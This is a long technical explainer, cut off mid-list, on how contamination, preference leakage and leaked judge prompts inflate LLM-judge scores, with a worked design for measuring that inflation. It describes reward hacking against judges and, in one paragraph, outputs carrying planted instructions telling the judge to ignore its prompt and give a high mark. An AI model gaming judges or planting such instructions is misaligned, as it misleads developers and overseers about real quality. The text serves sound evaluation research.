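# Judge contamination and prompt leakage when language models grade optimised outputs

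## How contamination and prompt leakage inflate a judge's scores

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score another system's outputs, or to choose the better of two. Developers use LLM judges for work that no simple program can check, such as summaries, reports and open-ended advice, because human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

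Developers now use judges' scores to build systems as well as to grade them, and then quote a judge's score as evidence that the system improved. That evidence is weaker than it looks if the judge was trained on the system's outputs or related text, or if the judge's instructions reached the people or software tuning the system. In either case, the score can rise without the outputs improving.

### Judges and optimisers

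The two basic kinds of judge prompt are scoring prompts, where the judge grades a single output, and pairwise prompts, where it picks the better of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical scoring prompt, in which the judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

Either form can include a rubric (a written list of the judge's criteria) or a reference answer. Reference answers can greatly reduce grading errors. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, with the answers presented in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. For long reports, the reference answer is often a set of gold nuggets, which are question-and-answer pairs that a good report is expected to cover.

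An optimiser is any process that changes or selects outputs to raise a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) sorts optimisers by whether they alter the model's weights, the choice among its outputs, or its prompt.

- Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that outputs with high scores become more likely. Preference training does so from pairs in which the judge has marked one output as better.
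- Best-of-N selection draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Re-ranking reorders a list by score, and filtering drops whatever the judge rejects.
- Prompt search rewrites the system's instructions and keeps the versions that score well.

The judge whose scores feed this process is the training judge. A held-out judge is one whose scores the optimiser never receives.

### Two directions of exposure

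Suppose a company has a system that summarises court rulings. The team tunes it until the average grade from a language model judge rises from 6.8 to 7.9 out of 10, and wants to know whether the summaries are better.

A judge is contaminated when its training exposed it to the optimiser's outputs, or to text from the same source, in a way that can change its scores for those outputs. For example, the company might have published thousands of its summaries, which the judge's developer then collected in a web crawl. More likely, the team has a strong model write example summaries, trains its own system on them, and then uses a judge from the same model family. That judge may never have seen the company's summaries, but their phrasing and layout come from a model related to it.

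Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this second route in *Preference Leakage*. It arises when the judge is the same model that wrote the training data, when one of the two models descends from the other, or when both belong to one family. The trained system picks up incidental features of style, format and wording that the judge already favours. In most of the model pairs tested, judges favoured systems trained on the judges' own outputs.

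Familiar text may score higher because it is more predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges gave higher marks than human raters did to text with low perplexity, which is text the judge can easily predict, whether or not the judge had written it. Training a judge on a system's outputs ought to make those outputs easier to predict and so raise their marks.

The second step of that argument has weaker support than the first. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models through successive stages of training. In each family, the later stories were more familiar to the trained model. When asked which story was better, though, the trained models barely shifted towards predictable writing. No estimate of that shift reached one percentage point, and the data rule out a shift above about five points on the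 widest pairs. The judges read only the other family's stories, so the experiment tests for a general preference for predictable prose, not a preference for text the judge has already seen. Still, the result is a reason to treat exposure as a risk to be measured rather than an established bias.

In prompt leakage, by contrast, the optimiser or its developers know, or can guess, the judge's prompt, rubric or answer key. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of leakage in *Insider Knowledge*. The court summariser can illustrate them. If the team knows only the criteria, such as that a summary must name the parties and cite its sources, it can build the system around them. If it has the judge's exact prompt, it can run the judge's check on every sentence and delete those that fail before anyone grades the summary. If it has the gold nuggets, it can write each summary to answer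 them. The paper's test system reached near-perfect scores when it used both the exact prompts and the nuggets.

### What exposure does to a score

A simple decomposition shows when any of this matters. For a given system and judge,

score = true quality + judge bias + noise.

Quality is what careful, independent assessment would find, on the judge's scale. Bias is the judge's systematic error on that system's outputs, and noise is whatever averages out over more test items. Subtracting the score before tuning from the score after gives

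change in score = change in quality + change in bias + noise.

Suppose the summariser's quality rose from 6.0 to 6.3 while the judge's bias in its favour rose from 0.8 to 1.6. The reported gain would be 1.1 points, and no one could tell from the judge's scores alone that only 0.3 of it came from better quality. The other 0.8 is inflation, which is any rise in judge score beyond the rise in quality.

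A bias that affects every system equally cancels when their scores are compared. If the judge adds 0.8 to every score, all the grades are too high but the ranking is still right. Wahi makes the same point about optimisation. If a judge's only fault is a constant offset, best-of-N selection cannot systematically make outputs worse, however large N becomes. Judges do differ in their offsets, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this difference severity, a tendency of some judges to give lower marks than others for identical ability. Severity does no harm while one judge grades every system, but it distorts a comparison between last year's score from one judge and this year's from another.

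Different judges often have different biases. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models took first place on one benchmark depending on which of five judges graded them. One of them, Qwen, tied for first when it judged itself, although the five judges together ranked it last.

Optimisation makes matters worse because it changes the bias. The optimiser responds to the total score, so points gained from bias count as much as points gained from quality, and it will favour whichever are easier to gain. It can do this without a model of the judge's defect, by keeping whatever scores well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this when they used reinforcement learning to train language models against judges that graded without first reasoning in writing. The training judge's scores kept rising, while those given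 by a separate, stronger judge began to fall.

Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines as behaviour that raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. Inflation is a broader term that also covers scores that rise while quality stays the same, and real gains that the judge overstates. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measures inflation in this broader sense by tracking the gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that match a hidden answer key.

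For judges that only pass or fail an output, the arithmetic is slightly different, and Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works it out. Let p be the share of outputs that are truly good. The judge passes some fraction of the good ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly passes some fraction of the bad ones (its false-positive rate), so

pass rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

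If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on both systems, a real gain of 2 percentage points is measured as a smaller gain of 1.7 points. If its sensitivity is instead 87% on the new system's outputs, and the true rate p rises from 63% to 65%, the same real gain is measured as a loss of 0.25 points.

The formula can also show inflation. If p stays at 63% for both systems, nothing has improved. But if the false-positive rate on the tuned outputs rises from 5% to 15% because the optimiser has found bad outputs that the judge passes, the pass rate rises from 58.6% to 62.3%. A bigger test set does not help, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. The team would just become more confident in a 3.7-point gain that does not exist.

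### Four problems that are easy to confuse with these

The best-known form is benchmark contamination, in which test questions, or close variants, appear in the training data of the model under evaluation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes how this inflates a model's apparent ability. The judge may still be entirely accurate. If the court summariser was trained on the rulings in the test, its summaries of them may really be good, but it would be a mistake to expect the same quality on new rulings. In the terms used above, quality on the test items has risen and bias has not. This distinction is less clear when the leaked item is an answer key, because a memorised reference answer is both test data and judge material.

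A judge's preference for its own text is also a separate problem, though closely related to preference leakage, in which the judge favours text from another model that learned from the judge or from models related to it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they thought their data too limited to settle whether the judges favoured their own text.

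How far judges favour their own outputs is still not settled. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference, on average, to judges being unsure which answer is right. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 choices by five models and found no detectable preference for a model's own prose; the analysis would probably have detected an effect above roughly four percentage points. The models did share a strong preference for machine-written text over human text. That bias largely cancels when two language models are compared, but not when one side of the comparison is human. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference on a coding benchmark among the outputs most familiar to the judge, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation there.

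Planted instructions attack the judge as it reads the output. The output contains a line telling the judge to ignore its prompt and give a high mark. This can work even if the judge has never seen the system's text before and the attacker hasn't seen the judge's prompt, although seeing the prompt would help the attacker.

Ordinary overfitting to a judge's errors is the hardest problem to distinguish from prompt leakage, because the outputs can look the same. In a case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt search surrounded every explanation with boilerplate full of vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. Wahi reports that the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% in a similar case. Someone who had read the rubric could have written the same boilerplate, but a search that receives only scores can also arrive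 at it by trial and error, so keeping the rubric secret would not have prevented it.

These threats can all occur together, and some tend to. The court summariser's team might train on the judge model's summaries, read the judge's public rubric, and then overfit to whatever errors remain. Combinations are especially likely under circularity, where a system uses its evaluator, or a close copy, as one of its own components. The test system in *Insider Knowledge* filtered its sentences with the evaluator's own prompts, and both ran on the same Llama model. A leaked prompt can also help someone write a planted instruction that fits it. However, the remedy for one threat does not carry over to another. Keeping the prompt secret does not help if the judge is from the same family as the model that produced the training data, nor does using an unrelated judge once the answer key has leaked.

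### Accidents and real improvements

Contamination and prompt leakage can happen without any intent to cheat, so developers' good faith is poor evidence that an evaluation is sound. Dietz and colleagues point out that developers may train with a model, or write prompts, that happen to resemble the judge's. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) add that even when a system and its evaluator are built independently, common training data or shared rules of thumb can cause contamination.

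A higher score after exposure doesn't prove inflation, because following the judge's criteria may improve the output. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* gives the clearest demonstration that quality and bias can rise together. It re-ranked the results of 60 search systems from the 2024 round of TREC, an annual evaluation campaign, using UMBRELA, an open-source LLM judge of relevance. Human assessors' labels showed that the re-ranked lists were better. But when UMBRELA was also used to score those lists, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, while the human labels put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. UMBRELA and the humans disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, up from about 8% before the re-ranking.

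Results can be less clear in small comparisons. *Insider Knowledge* compares two of its team's own reports on one topic, one from the plain system and one built with the evaluator's prompts and answer key. The team could not agree on which report held more relevant facts, though one member found the citations in the second more faithful.

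## Planning a comparison that can separate real gains from inflation

To learn how much of a rise in a judge's score is inflation, an evaluator needs outputs with different degrees of exposure to the judge, and human scores for the same outputs. Planning starts with identifying the exposure that already exists, because it determines which comparisons are still possible.

### The exposure table

An exposure table has a row for each part of the judge that could leak: its weights, prompt, rubric, answer key and scores. Each row records who or what has seen that part, when, and how. Few people see a judge's weights, so that row instead records which of the system's texts were used to train the judge, and which models in the system learned from the judge or related models.

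Existing documentation schemes come close to this. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) sets out 45 questions for users of LLM judges to answer, covering details such as the judge's model family and version, its full prompt and its tuning. None of the questions directly covers whether the people who built the graded system had seen the judge. The answers still help, because tracing a copied prompt requires its text.

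Here is a table for the court summariser, with some details added.

| Part of the judge | Who or what has seen it | When | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The summariser, which learned from 20,000 summaries by an older model in the judge's family | February | Distillation (training one model on another's outputs); shared model family |
| Weights | Unknown: the judge's developer may have collected the company's published summaries | Any time after May | Web crawl |
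| Prompt | Two engineers, and anyone who knows the public template they adapted | Template public since 2024; adapted in March | Public code; copied template |
| Rubric | The whole team, including the author of the summariser's instructions | March | Internal document |
| Answer key | Two lawyers, and the model that drafted its questions, which also wrote the training summaries | April | Shared model |
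| Scores | The optimiser, and a manager who chose among 12 versions by average score | March to June | Repeated scoring |

Judge prompts are copied more often than one might expect. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge to build LLM judges of search relevance, whose prompts, code and 42 sets of judge labels were released. One of the organisers' baselines reused a prompt design that Microsoft researchers had published earlier, and UMBRELA, an open-source relevance judge, uses a similar prompt. An engineer who borrows a filter from one project and an evaluator who borrows a judge from another could end up with nearly the same prompt without knowing it.

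The manager in the last row never saw an individual grade, but her choice still counts as exposure. Wahi notes that even an aggregate score carries information if it is repeatedly used to choose which version to keep or when to stop tuning. The manager did a small best-of-N selection by hand when she kept the best of 12 versions.

If the team does not know whether exposure happened, it should write "unknown" and plan as if it had. The table also shows that the engineers have read the judge's prompt, so they can't produce outputs tuned on that judge's scores alone. Someone else would have to write a new prompt and keep it from them.

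### Using the tropes taxonomy to find missed routes

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues catalogue 14 ways LLM evaluation can mislead, each with a guardrail and a way to measure its effect. They sort the tropes into four groups by whether the fault lies in the measurement, the validation of the judge, the system under test or the human assessors. Not all of the tropes concern exposure, but several point to table entries that a team could easily leave out.

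A bought-in component can introduce circularity, for example when a search tool ranks passages with a relevance prompt much like the evaluator's. The proposed guardrail rules out any judge if the same or a closely related procedure *may* be part of the system, which in practice means asking suppliers what their components use.

Another risk is the predictable secret, private material that a language model can guess. The test system in *Insider Knowledge* wrote its own questions to guide each report. Dietz and colleagues report that one of these questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff, was also in the human assessors' answer key, although nobody had tuned the system to imitate the key. An evaluator can test for this by asking a model to predict the key, replacing the real key with the prediction, and checking whether the ranking of systems changes.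 The guardrail is to make secrets varied and complex enough to be hard to guess. The taxonomy does not discuss a drawback of this guardrail, which is that it can exclude important questions. For a court ruling, "Who won?" is easy to guess, but a key without it would be a poor test of a summary.

Dates matter because providers update or retire judge models without notice. The taxonomy's guardrail is to keep revalidating the judge. Each new version also needs its own row in the exposure table, because summaries published in May cannot have influenced a judge whose training ended in March but could be in its successor's training data. A related trope is a training loop, in which a judge's labels train a system and the system's outputs then help train the next judge. The guardrail for this is that anyone who releases training data should state where it came from and to what extent language models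 produced it.

The table should also include human raters, because people who see a model's verdict before giving their own tend to conform to it, even when it is demonstrably wrong. The taxonomy suggests planting flipped labels in the raters' work and rewarding those who catch them. For the comparison below, it is simpler never to show raters the judge's scores.

Against a judge's taste for its own family's text, the taxonomy proposes reserving a model family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote that leaves out the system's relatives. Valence, an AI coaching company and one of the paper's case studies, uses separate models for generating and scoring. This deals only with shared model families, not with the rest of the table. (How to choose a held-out judge is a later subject.)

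### Three arms, three scorers

The comparison needs three sets of outputs, or arms. All three start from the same system and cover the same test rulings, none of which the team used in tuning.

- The unoptimised arm is the system as it stood before anyone tuned it against the judge.
- The score-only arm is the result of tuning with the judge's scores and nothing else. The judge's written explanations must stay out of it, because they can repeat the rubric almost word for word.
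- The prompt-known arm comes from the same optimiser, with the judge's prompt available to it.

The training judge, a held-out judge and people then score all three. Suppose the scales have been aligned beforehand and the averages come out like this:

| Scorer | Unoptimised | Score-only | Prompt-known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Held-out judge | 5.0 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

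For each optimised arm,

inflation = (rise in the training judge's score) − (rise in people's score).

A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change in one scorer's ratings from the change in another's. Tuning on scores alone gives (6.4 − 5.0) − (5.9 − 5.0) = 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 points of inflation. Tuning with the prompt known gives (7.8 − 5.0) − (6.0 − 5.0) = 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8 points. The leak therefore adds 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 points of inflation and 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 points of real quality.

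*SeekJudge* (2026) gives a real example of the same subtraction. It trained agents to operate a computer and compared the rise in each training judge's pass rate with the rise under a rule-based check. Over 75 training steps, the part of the rise that the check did not confirm averaged 4.2 points for one judge, 25.0 for another and 2.9 for a third. The third judge was too harsh throughout, starting 16.9 points below the rule-based check and ending 13.9 below. Anyone who looked only at the final scores would have correctly concluded that this judge underrated the agent, but might have missed that training had still inflated its pass rate.

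### Aligning the scales

The subtraction works only if a point represents the same difference in quality on the judge's scale as on the human scale. It removes a constant offset between the two scales but not a difference in spread. If the judge's scores are spread 1.5 times as widely as people's, a real gain of 0.9 will appear as 1.35, and the subtraction will give 0.45 points of inflation where there is none. Rahmani and colleagues found that many of the challenge's judges ranked systems consistently but differed in their absolute scores, so good agreement on rankings does not show that the scales match. Wahi advises reporting the judge's score and the independent score separately, along with the gap between them.

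To align the scales, the evaluator can have the judge and people score a separate set of summaries, ranging from poor to excellent, and fit a conversion from the judge's marks to people's. These summaries should come from models unrelated to the judge or the summariser, and the conversion must be final before anyone scores the arms. A conversion fitted to the arms themselves would remove inflation along with differences in scale, so the comparison could not detect it.

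Even a good conversion leaves some offset between judge and human scores, and its size can depend on where a text comes from. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge gave work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85, while people gave it 3.52. For work produced with Claude models, the judge's average was 3.56 and people's was 3.40. Subtracting the unoptimised arm's score removes this kind of offset as long as tuning does not change it.

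The same subtraction can hide preference leakage. All three arms descend from a summariser trained on text from the judge's model family. If the judge favours that family's text equally in every arm, the bias cancels out of the inflation figures. It would appear instead in the unoptimised arm, where the judge's score would be higher than the 5.0 people gave. Measuring preference leakage properly requires comparing systems trained on text from the judge's family with systems trained on other text.

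### What each arm and scorer controls for

The unoptimised arm provides a baseline, so errors the judge was already making don't count as inflation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a baseline in its definition of exploitation, counting an exploit only when the share of outputs that are wrong, accepted by the judge and of a particular type is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks. Without the unoptimised arm, the team could still calculate the 1.3 points due to the leak, from (7.8 − 6.4) − (6.0 − 5.9), but it couldn't calculate the 0.5 or the 1.8, or tell whether tuning had improved the summaries.

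The score-only arm lets the team separate the effect of the leak from ordinary overfitting. With only the unoptimised and prompt-known arms, the team would find 1.8 points of inflation and probably attribute all of it to the leak. It might then focus on keeping the prompt secret, which in this example would still leave 0.5 points of inflation.

Leaving out the prompt-known arm does less damage. The team would still have a fair estimate of inflation when the prompt is secret, but wouldn't know how much a leak would add. But if the exposure table shows that the prompt had already leaked, the supposed score-only arm is a prompt-known arm, leaving no true score-only arm to compare it with.

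Human scorers are the hardest to do without. *Insider Knowledge* had nearly the full set of arms but did not have people score them systematically, so it shows how much exposure can change a score but not how much of that change was inflation.

A held-out judge only partly fills that gap. In the example, it gives the prompt-known arm 6.7. Of the 1.8 points of inflation, 1.1 are specific to the training judge and the other 0.7 also raise the held-out judge's score. A team without human scores would mistake the 0.7 for real improvement. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model during training with both its training judge and a stronger judge from another family. They did not interpret the size of the difference between the two scores, because the stronger judge can also be wrong. They relied instead on the direction of the curves, since a fixed bias in either judge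 cannot make one score fall while the other rises. They concede that a judge whose errors change as the model changes could produce that pattern.

The comparison also depends on what the held-out judge shares with the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used reference judges with the same prompts, rubrics and scoring rule as the training judge, so that any gap came from the choice of judge model. A test of prompt leakage also needs to vary the prompt, because text tailored to a leaked prompt may well score highly with a new model given that same prompt. Running the held-out model with both the leaked prompt and a fresh prompt for the same rubric would show how much the score depends on the prompt's wording.

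Human scores also need protection from bias. The raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did not know which model had produced a text, which experimental condition it came from or what score the judge had given it. The summariser's raters should be blinded in the same way, and they should have the rulings in front of them. If a polished but wrong summary misleads them, the formula will count the effect of the polish as quality.

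If people see no improvement in the score-only arm, the judge may have misled the optimiser, or the optimiser may have been unable to improve the system with any reward. Adding a control trained with the same recipe but rewarded for correct answers can help distinguish these explanations, and it takes relatively few resources. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) included such a control. Training against judges produced no detectable gain in accuracy. With the correct-answer reward, one model gained 5.4 percentage points, which indicates that the judge's reward was the problem. Another gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so it is unclear whether the judge's reward was at fault for that model.

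The other check is that the arms differ as planned. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) wanted to test a model on code in which he had destroyed the links between variable names, but the transformation he first ran preserved every link. He recommends making such a check mandatory. For the summariser, someone should search the score-only arm's instructions and logs for phrases from the judge's prompt, and confirm that the prompt-known arm's optimiser used that prompt.

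### Matching length and compute

If the prompt-known summaries are twice as long as the others, nobody can tell whether the judge is rewarding the leak or the length. No standard correction will fix this afterwards, because judges react to length differently. Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five models favoured longer answers even when the extra text was filler, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that judges generally became less accurate as outputs grew longer on three of six datasets. A rubric may remove the effect, as *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no length bias when judges used one to mark exam answers.

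Giving every arm the same length limit from the start, then checking that average lengths are close, is safer than trimming finished summaries, which may cut the part that made one of them good. *Insider Knowledge* set a shared limit in this way at three different lengths. However, if the optimiser inflates scores partly through padding, a length-matched comparison will leave that inflation out. A team that intends to release the system without a limit should also run an unrestricted comparison and report both.

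Both arms need the same compute because a larger search finds more good outputs and also more of the judge's rare mistakes. If the prompt-known arm keeps the best of 100 candidates and the score-only arm the best of 10, the 1.3-point difference could come from the extra 90. The arms should have the same number of candidates, judge calls and training steps, the same rule for picking the final version, and roughly the same amount of engineers' time. Yang and colleagues compared all their runs over steps 400 to 600 because exploitation grows with training time.

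The leaked prompt gives the optimiser extra instructions, which might help regardless of their content. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, recommends a placebo of comparable length in experiments on rewriting web pages for AI search. The equivalent here would be to give the score-only optimiser a judge prompt for an unrelated task.

Each arm also needs several independent tuning runs, because an optimiser may find an exploit in one run and miss it in the next. A thousand summaries from one run measure that run well, but they don't show how much results vary between runs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* therefore calculates its uncertainty by resampling whole runs, and the summariser's team should do the same.

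### What to fix in writing

An evaluator who has seen the scores can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding choice that improves them. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) measured how easily this happens by varying prompts, output formats and sampling settings on two tasks with no real effect to find, one of which was detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In their preregistered test, seven configurations produced a false effect on an existing model, but six of them did not produce one on the next eligible model released.

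Before anyone sees a score from the three arms, the plan should settle:

- the main figure (here, the extra inflation due to the leak), its formula, and the smallest value that would matter in practice;
- the exact version, prompt and sampling settings of each judge, and the scale conversion;
- the test rulings, length limit, compute budget, number of runs, and rule for choosing the final version;
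- what to do with replies that nobody can parse, for example one retry with identical settings and then exclusion;
- the instructions to raters, how to calculate the uncertainty, and what the team will do if inflation turns out to be large.

The number of human labels belongs in the plan too, and takes a calculation of its own.

Thomas and colleagues would go further and commit to a judge that does not exist yet, by writing down rules for choosing it. No one can have tuned the summariser on the scores of an unreleased model. The new judge could still have learned from the company's published summaries, or come from the same family as the model that wrote the training data, so its weights would need a new entry in the exposure table.

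Publishing a plan that contains the judge's prompt would leak the prompt. The team can instead publish a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and release the plan later. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its criteria, prompts and judging scripts with a hash before collecting data, and its software stopped if a provider returned a different model from the one named in the plan. Corrections went into a new version with its own hash, and the original stayed in place.

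Plans can change for good reasons. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) amended its plan once, after an independent review of the design and before calculating any of the statistics that would test its hypotheses. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) lists every change with its date and how far the experiment had got by then, so readers can tell whether each change was made before or after the scores came in.

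## How far judges favour models trained on related models' text

The court summariser was trained on text from an older model related to the one that now grades it. Li and colleagues measured how much such a link can add to a score. In one of their comparisons, two judges picked different winners, each favouring the student model trained on that judge's own text. Their study appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, but its models date from 2024. Newer studies of related models have mostly measured smaller effects.

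### Three kinds of related judge

In preference leakage, a data generator writes answers to prompts, a student model learns from those answers, and a judge related to the generator grades what the student then writes. The generator and the judge may be the same model, belong to one family, or be linked by inheritance, meaning that one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. Models in one family, such as two versions or sizes of GPT, usually share an architecture and much of their original training data.

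The formal definition compares two judges on the same answers. Let y be the student's answers, J a judge related to the generator, and J′ an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. Preference leakage occurs when

average of J(y) > average of J′(y).

The comparison depends heavily on the two judges being equally good. If they aren't, J's mark may be higher only because J′ underrated the answers. The main experiments do not test whether the judges are equally good.

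### The experiment and its score

Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered them, which gave three training sets. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set. They started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included text from other language models.

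The three generators then judged pairs of students on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). The students in each pair shared a base model and had seen the same prompts, so they differed mainly in which model had written their training answers.

The preference leakage score compares how a student does when its own teacher is the judge with how it does when the other student's teacher is. For each student,

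lift = (win rate with own teacher − average of its two win rates) ÷ average of its two win rates,

and the score is the mean of the two students' lifts. Here are the results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, so its lift is (55.1 − 45.95) ÷ 45.95 = 19.9%. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and its lift is (63.2 − 54.05) ÷ 54.05 = 16.9%. The score is the mean of these, 18.4%.

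That figure is easy to misread as the number of points a judge adds to its student's win rate. When there are no ties, the formula reduces to

score = d ÷ 4m(1 − m),

where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student, and m is their average. If the students are evenly matched, m is 0.5 and the score is simply the gap, which here is 18.3 points. If both judges are equally biased and the truth lies midway between them, each adds about 9 points to its own student's win rate.

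The same gap also produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. If the weaker student's average win rate were 20%, an 18.3-point gap would give a score of 28.6%. Scores from one-sided contests therefore aren't directly comparable with scores from close ones.

### How large the effect was

The next table gives the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. The pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, come from a follow-up experiment.

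| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six pairs show a clear effect with both base models. The other two are close to zero, and both include LLaMA.

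The large scores are unlikely to be sampling noise. When Li and colleagues resampled the Arena-Hard questions for the original three pairs, only the scores for the GPT-4o and LLaMA pair were indistinguishable from zero. The wording of the judge's prompt made more difference. Rewriting it raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score for the Mistral students from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard, but lowered it only from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A ten-point difference between two Arena-Hard scores may therefore reflect only how the judge's prompt was worded. The preference for related models also appeared in Chinese, where a Qwen 3 8B student averaged 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

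A score near zero doesn't show that either judge is unbiased. GPT-4o and LLaMA might both favour GPT-4o's student by the same amount, in which case their biases would cancel out. Or the two teachers might write so similarly, in the respects that affect judges' ratings, that neither student has much advantage.

The size of the effect depends on which two models are paired, so a team can't take one judge's leakage from one comparison and apply it to another. Three human annotators compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, and against their majority verdicts Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its own students and LLaMA the weakest. But the scores are inconsistent with each judge having a fixed amount of bias. If each did, the Mistral scores for Gemini, GPT-4o and LLaMA would imply biases of roughly 20, 4 and −4 points. The GPT-4o and Claude score would then imply about 7 for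 Claude, so Gemini and Claude together should score about 27%, but they scored 11.8%.

### What makes it larger or smaller

Because of cost, most follow-up experiments used only the Mistral models trained on text from GPT-4o and Gemini. The score fell as the generator and the judge became less closely related.

| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
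| Generator learned from the judge's text, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator learned from the judge's text, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge's answers wrote the training data for a fresh Mistral student. Most of the effect remained despite this intermediate step. A system trained on public datasets or the outputs of open models can therefore pick up a judge's style even if its developers have never used that judge.

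In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still generated the training data, but other models from their families were the judges. The 8.9% came from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the 2.8% from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data, but weaker judging could also explain part of it. A judge that makes more random errors produces win rates closer to 50%, which shrinks the gap between two judges whether or not they are biased. The 2.8% is therefore poor evidence that an older model from the generator's family judges fairly.

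The inheritance tests also covered only generators that learned from the judge. They don't show what happens when a judge learns from the optimiser's text, as it might after a web crawl. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) comes a little closer, because it trained Mistral 7B judges on verdicts from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was more accurate on standard benchmarks but did notably worse on a test set designed to reveal bias, and the trained judges tended to rank their teacher's own answers too highly. Both the teacher's choices and its written feedback contributed to the bias. Still, these judges learned from verdicts, not from the answers they went on to grade. Testing that kind of exposure takes a different experiment, which the next section discusses.

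Most real training sets mix several sources. To imitate this, the researchers built sets of 30,000 examples in which 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% were the generator's answers and the rest were either human-written text or answers from various other models. The score rose with the generator's share, with no visible threshold below which it vanished. But even the 10% mix contained 3,000 of the generator's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few dozen stray examples would matter.

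Smaller students generally had higher scores, but the difference was modest. Scores for LLaMA 3 students fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Among Qwen 2.5 students, the 3-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 35.4%, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 27.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur constantly, such as formatting, but they did not test that explanation.

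The training method made far more difference:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the generator's answers, gave the 23.6% already reported.
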